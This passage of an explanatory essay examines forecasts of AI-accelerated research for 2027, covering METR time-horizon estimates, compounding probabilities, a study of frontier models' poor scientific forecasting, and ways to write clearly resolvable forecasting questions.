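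| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the methods draw on the same few sources about one company, so the dates do not independently confirm one another. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high, correcting it would shift several of the dates in the same direction.

The last row has a problem of its own. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one that Lifland and colleagues now infer, which is 1.7-fold from AI alone. They then discarded every run that did not match it. This treats the speed-up as known, although METR's own range is wide. Suppose that a forecaster gives such a speed-up a 4% chance beforehand, and that METR's evidence is ten times as likely to turn up if it is real as if it is not (an invented figure).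 Then the chance that it is real becomes

$$\frac{0.04 \times 10}{0.04 \times 10 + 0.96} \approx 29\%.$$

The model's 4% may have been far too low, and Lifland and colleagues think something in the model was wrong. If so, there is less reason to trust the date it produces after their filtering. They wrote quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they warn of possible errors.

Other forecasts point the same way. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and thinks Anthropic has already met it. Davidson thinks AI is better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster. But all of them are interpreting the same METR report, and Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures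 Project have followed each other's work for years.

### Why is a forecast of capability not a forecast of scientific progress?

Even a perfect forecast of model capabilities would leave several steps uncertain. Suppose that someone is 80% confident that public models will reach a horizon of 200 hours by September 2027. If they do, the forecaster gives a 50% chance that most laboratories in some field will hand long tasks to agents by the end of the year. If that happens too, there is a 40% chance that experiments and reviewing will keep up. The chance of all this is

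$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 16\%.$$

Someone can thus be confident about the models and still doubt that the field will move much faster in 2027.

Timing matters as well. If a model comes out at the end of September and immediately doubles the pace of a field, the year will contain nine months at the old pace and three at twice that pace. Progress over the whole year will be

$$\frac{9 + 3 \times 2}{12} = 1.25$$

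times the usual amount. A forecast can be right about the models and the doubling, and the year as a whole will still fall well short of a twofold speed-up.

A model with a given time horizon is also more useful in fields where mistakes are found quickly. AI Productivity describes Cotra's argument that a month-long software project is usually dozens of smaller tasks, many of which agents can do in parallel. Suppose a project consists of ten 27-hour tasks, and an agent completes each one correctly half the time. If nobody notices failures, the chance that the whole project is sound is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If a test exposes every failure and the agent tries again, it needs two attempts per task on average, or about 20 for the project. A model that is very useful to a programmer with good tests is therefore nearly useless to a scientist who would discover the mistake a year later.

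Knowing a lot of science doesn't seem to be enough to predict which research will succeed. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*). GPT-5.4 was the best at recognising methods, picking the one that had worked from four options 79% of the time. But when predicting whether a described result would occur, it was right 49% of the time. Random guessing would have done about as well, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

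In one example, GPT-5.4 predicted that drugs that make opioid painkillers more effective in mice without increasing their dangerous effects would be reported in November 2029. The result had appeared in December 2025. All six models dated advances too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. This is weaker evidence that their forecasts are too pessimistic than it seems, because Wu and colleagues included only advances that had happened by March 2026. If a model spreads its predictions over several years, they will nearly always be too late for advances chosen this way. The poor result on yes-or-no questions is more worrying for anyone who wants to use AI to choose experiments, though newer models may do better.

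### How could a question about 2027 have a clear answer?

"Will AI speed up science in 2027?" is a poor forecasting question because optimists and skeptics could both claim to have been right. A better question specifies a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge with no stake in the answer. The AI Digest's yearly survey on AI progress already takes this approach, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares its 2025 forecasts with what happened.

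Even careful people can misreport a forecast. LEAP described a scenario of rapid AI progress and asked its panel what percentage of members would choose it at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of the scenario. The two are different, because if every expert were certain that 23 out of 100 members would choose "rapid", they would all be nearly certain that it would not be the most popular answer. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

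For capabilities, a usable question might be whether METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 200 hours for a public model by 31 December 2027. The slow trend implies 90 hours and the fast one 270, so the answer would help to decide between them. The question should also specify what happens if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing horizons. Otherwise, it will be as ambiguous as Cotra's two predictions are now.

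For AI research, the natural threshold is a doubling. METR's estimate for all developers together is 1.4 times the earlier pace, so forecasters could ask whether the same calculation, with the same starting period and rules for choosing models, will give at least 2 at the end of 2027. If they left those rules open, someone could get almost any answer between 1.1 and 2.9 from Anthropic's data alone.

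Measuring progress in mathematics requires a fixed list of problems. In January 2027, a group of mathematicians could publish 200 open problems whose statements experts have already checked in Lean, then count how many have a proof or disproof that Lean accepts by the end of the year. To estimate the speed-up from AI, they would need to know how many problems on a comparable list people solved each year before AI. They would also have to choose the problems for their importance, since a company could otherwise solve the easiest hundred in a weekend.

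In the experimental sciences, a one-year question has to be about fast experiments. Sixty yeast or protein laboratories could each register the hypotheses they plan to test, and a lottery could give half the laboratories a large budget for AI agents. Forecasters would predict whether those laboratories will confirm at least 1.5 times as many hypotheses as the others by December, and outside laboratories would repeat a random sample of the results. If a disease takes 18 months to develop in mice, only smaller questions can be settled by then, such as whether laboratories with the agent budget started the right experiment sooner.
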